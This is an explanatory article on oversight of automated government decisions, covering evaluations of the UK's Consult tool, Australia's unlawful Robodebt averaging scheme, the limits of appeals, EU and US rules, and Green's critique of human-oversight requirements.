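The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help analyse the responses. Consult first proposes a list of themes, such as "treatments should require a licence", and officials can change the list. It then assigns one or more themes to each response.

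*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first evaluation of Consult on a live consultation, which was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Six expert reviewers looked at each response and corrected the themes Consult had assigned where necessary. They left the themes unchanged for 60 percent of responses and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response.

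The evaluation also used the F1 score, which compares two sets of themes for the same response:

F1 = 2 × *shared* / (2 × *shared* + *extra* + *missed*).

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer decides on A, B and C, they share two themes, and Consult has added none and missed one, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Consult averaged 0.76. In an earlier test, two human reviewers did not fully agree either, scoring 0.81 against each other.

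Errors on single responses matter less here than in a benefits office, because officials mainly want to know which views are common. Makinson and colleagues report that the corrections hardly changed the ranking of themes. In the one question they give as an example, the same three themes stayed on top, but the first two swapped places, which would have changed the answer given to a minister who asked for the public's main concern. Consult counted 318 responses for one theme and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

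Consult was worse at recognising that a theme was missing from its list. It labelled responses "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers did so 793 times. Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels were mistakes or marked a negative tone, but others pointed to new themes. The number of responses that mention a theme is also a poor guide to its importance if one engineer mentions a danger that 10,000 other people have overlooked.

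A much larger evaluation covered proposed reforms to British disability benefits. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses.

| Comparison | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the reviewers started from Consult's answers. Suppose Consult got 60 percent of responses wrong, and each of two reviewers independently corrected 45 percent of those errors. Each reviewer would change 27 percent of the answers and leave 73 percent unchanged, as in the evaluation. The reviewers would agree with each other about 70 percent of the time, which is less often than each would agree with Consult, even though Consult was wrong on most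 responses.

There is no evidence that Consult is that bad, but to rule it out, reviewers have to choose themes without seeing the tool's answers. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a similar tool this way. CAT scored 0.75 against people who had not seen its answers and 0.93 against people who had. The two tests used different questions, so automation bias may explain only part of the gap. Where the department could compare human analysts with one another, CAT generally agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, or better.

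Average scores can also hide low scores on difficult material. On responses that people submitted through a campaign website about disability benefits, Consult scored only 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In a second round with one reviewer per response, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI treats this as reassuring, but such a large change suggests that the score depends heavily on the themes and on how the reviewers work.

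These evaluations still give the public far more information than the VA disclosed about its script. They include error counts, disappointing results and tests for bias. Consult, for example, did about equally well on responses from people with and without disabilities. The teams were assessing tools they had helped to build, but the Incubator for AI has published Consult's code, so outsiders can test it too.

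The UK government plans to use Consult without having officials review every response. Officials will still check the themes and how Consult sorts responses into them. This plan seems reasonable for estimating how common each view is, if officials also sort a random sample themselves before they see Consult's answers. They should separately look for rare arguments, which a small sample will probably miss.

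### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates a wrong rule, although it involved no AI. From July 2015 to November 2019, the scheme compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. If someone did not explain a difference, the system spread the pay their employer had declared evenly over a period, often the whole period of employment the employer had given, according to a later public inquiry quoted in Self-Employed Australia. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so this averaging could produce debts that people did not owe.

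Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. If the employer's record gives the whole year as her period of employment, averaging puts her income at $1,000 in every fortnight. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. The system calculates that she should have received only $50 a fortnight and bills her for the other $450 for each of the 13 fortnights. The bill comes to $5,850, although she owes nothing.

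The annual total of $26,000 is correct, so adding up her income would not reveal the error. The formula also gives the right result for someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight, so a team that tested it only on people with steady jobs would have found nothing wrong.

LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, explains that officials had to be satisfied that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual income figure can't show. The government had used averaging before, but relatively rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt made averaging routine and left recipients to prove that they did not owe the money. Someone who no longer had pay slips from years earlier might have no way to prove it.

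Outsiders identified the problem long before the scheme ended. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, warned in 2017 about averaging, according to ANU Reporter. In 2019, Deanna Amato brought a test case to the Federal Court, and the government admitted the scheme was unlawful, as Whiteford recounts in The Conversation. The royal commission, a public inquiry, found in 2023 that Robodebt had produced inaccurate results and broken the law on how to calculate income, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator.

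The unlawful debts came to A$1.73 billion. Mortgage Business reports that more than 400,000 people were affected, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based on averaging, but it could not undo all the harm. The commission heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

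### What appeals can and can't find

An appeal tests a decision against evidence the system may not have had, such as the woman's pay slips. The person who appeals often knows the facts better than anyone in the office and has a strong reason to look for errors. A tribunal can also decide that the rule itself is unlawful, which a caseworker who has to apply the rule usually can't.

But appeals leave most decisions untested. Suppose an office stops benefits for 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of those 1,000 people, 100 appeal, and the tribunal corrects 80 of the decisions. Another 200 people appeal against correct decisions and lose. The office sees 80 errors, or 0.8 percent of its decisions, and appellants win 27 percent of their cases. Neither figure is close to the true error rate of 10 percent.

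In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) points out that many people lack the means or the knowledge to ask for a review. Those who do ask may wait a long time, and the wrong decision harms them in the meantime. People who don't appeal probably differ from those who do, so the office can't multiply its 80 known errors by ten to estimate the total. Appeals might come mostly from confident people with good records and miss errors affecting those who are ill or can't read the letter. Appeals also reveal few errors in the claimant's favour, because people seldom appeal against being paid too much.

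A successful appeal is more informative when software made the decision, because a faulty formula repeats its error in every similar case, while a caseworker may make an error only once. The office could therefore search for everyone else to whom it applied the formula. In Robodebt, tribunals rejected the use of averaging in numerous cases, yet the government continued the scheme until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

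An office can estimate how many errors appeals miss by having experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again from the original documents, including claims where nobody appealed. This takes staff time, but claimants don't have to do anything.

### What the law requires

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

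The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate.

In April 2025, a memo from the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to meet minimum requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive some requirements. Lavingia wrote his script before the memo came out, and it is not clear that a tool for choosing which contracts to cancel would count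 as high-impact.

Requiring tests can catch errors that requiring oversight misses, but only if the expected answers come from the right source. If Australia's government had tested Robodebt on 500 old claims with pay slips for each fortnight, it would very probably have seen the false debts. The system would have passed every test if the government had instead calculated the expected debts from averaged tax records.

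### The argument over human oversight

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining "meaningful".

His first objection is that people are bad at overseeing these systems. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores that favoured releasing a defendant before trial, and some studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An agency therefore can't show that its oversight works just because staff sometimes override the system's recommendations, since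 they may be overriding correct ones.

Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes a faulty system easier to adopt and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. But he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. He and the companies that supplied it also had far more control over its use than the officers did. Similarly, the VA and Lavingia answered criticism of the script by pointing to human review, but neither showed how many errors the reviewers caught.

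The main reply is that removing the person would be worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

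This is unusually good evidence because the staff were making real decisions, unaware of any experiment. It is limited because many of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and even a "correct" score is only the tool's estimate of risk. Besides having the score, the staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. A VA reviewer with the full contract and a day to ask the hospital about it would be in a similar position, but one with a few hours and a one-sentence form would not.

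Robodebt also partly supports the reply. According to Whiteford, the scheme reduced human investigation of differences between reported income and tax records. An official who had phoned the woman's employer could have learned that she stopped working mid-year. But an official who had to apply the averaging formula would have produced the same false debt by hand. Officials would have helped only if they had been free to look for better evidence and reject the formula's result.

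Green also opposes governments relying on machines alone. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why a system suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could use the system only after the public reviewed and approved the justification. This would slow useful tools as well as bad ones, and few people could judge a technical report. His demand for evidence is easier to adopt on its own. A benefits office could insert known errors into a trial run of old claims and count how many its caseworkers correct. If the caseworkers miss most of the errors, the office has to give them more time and better information or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.
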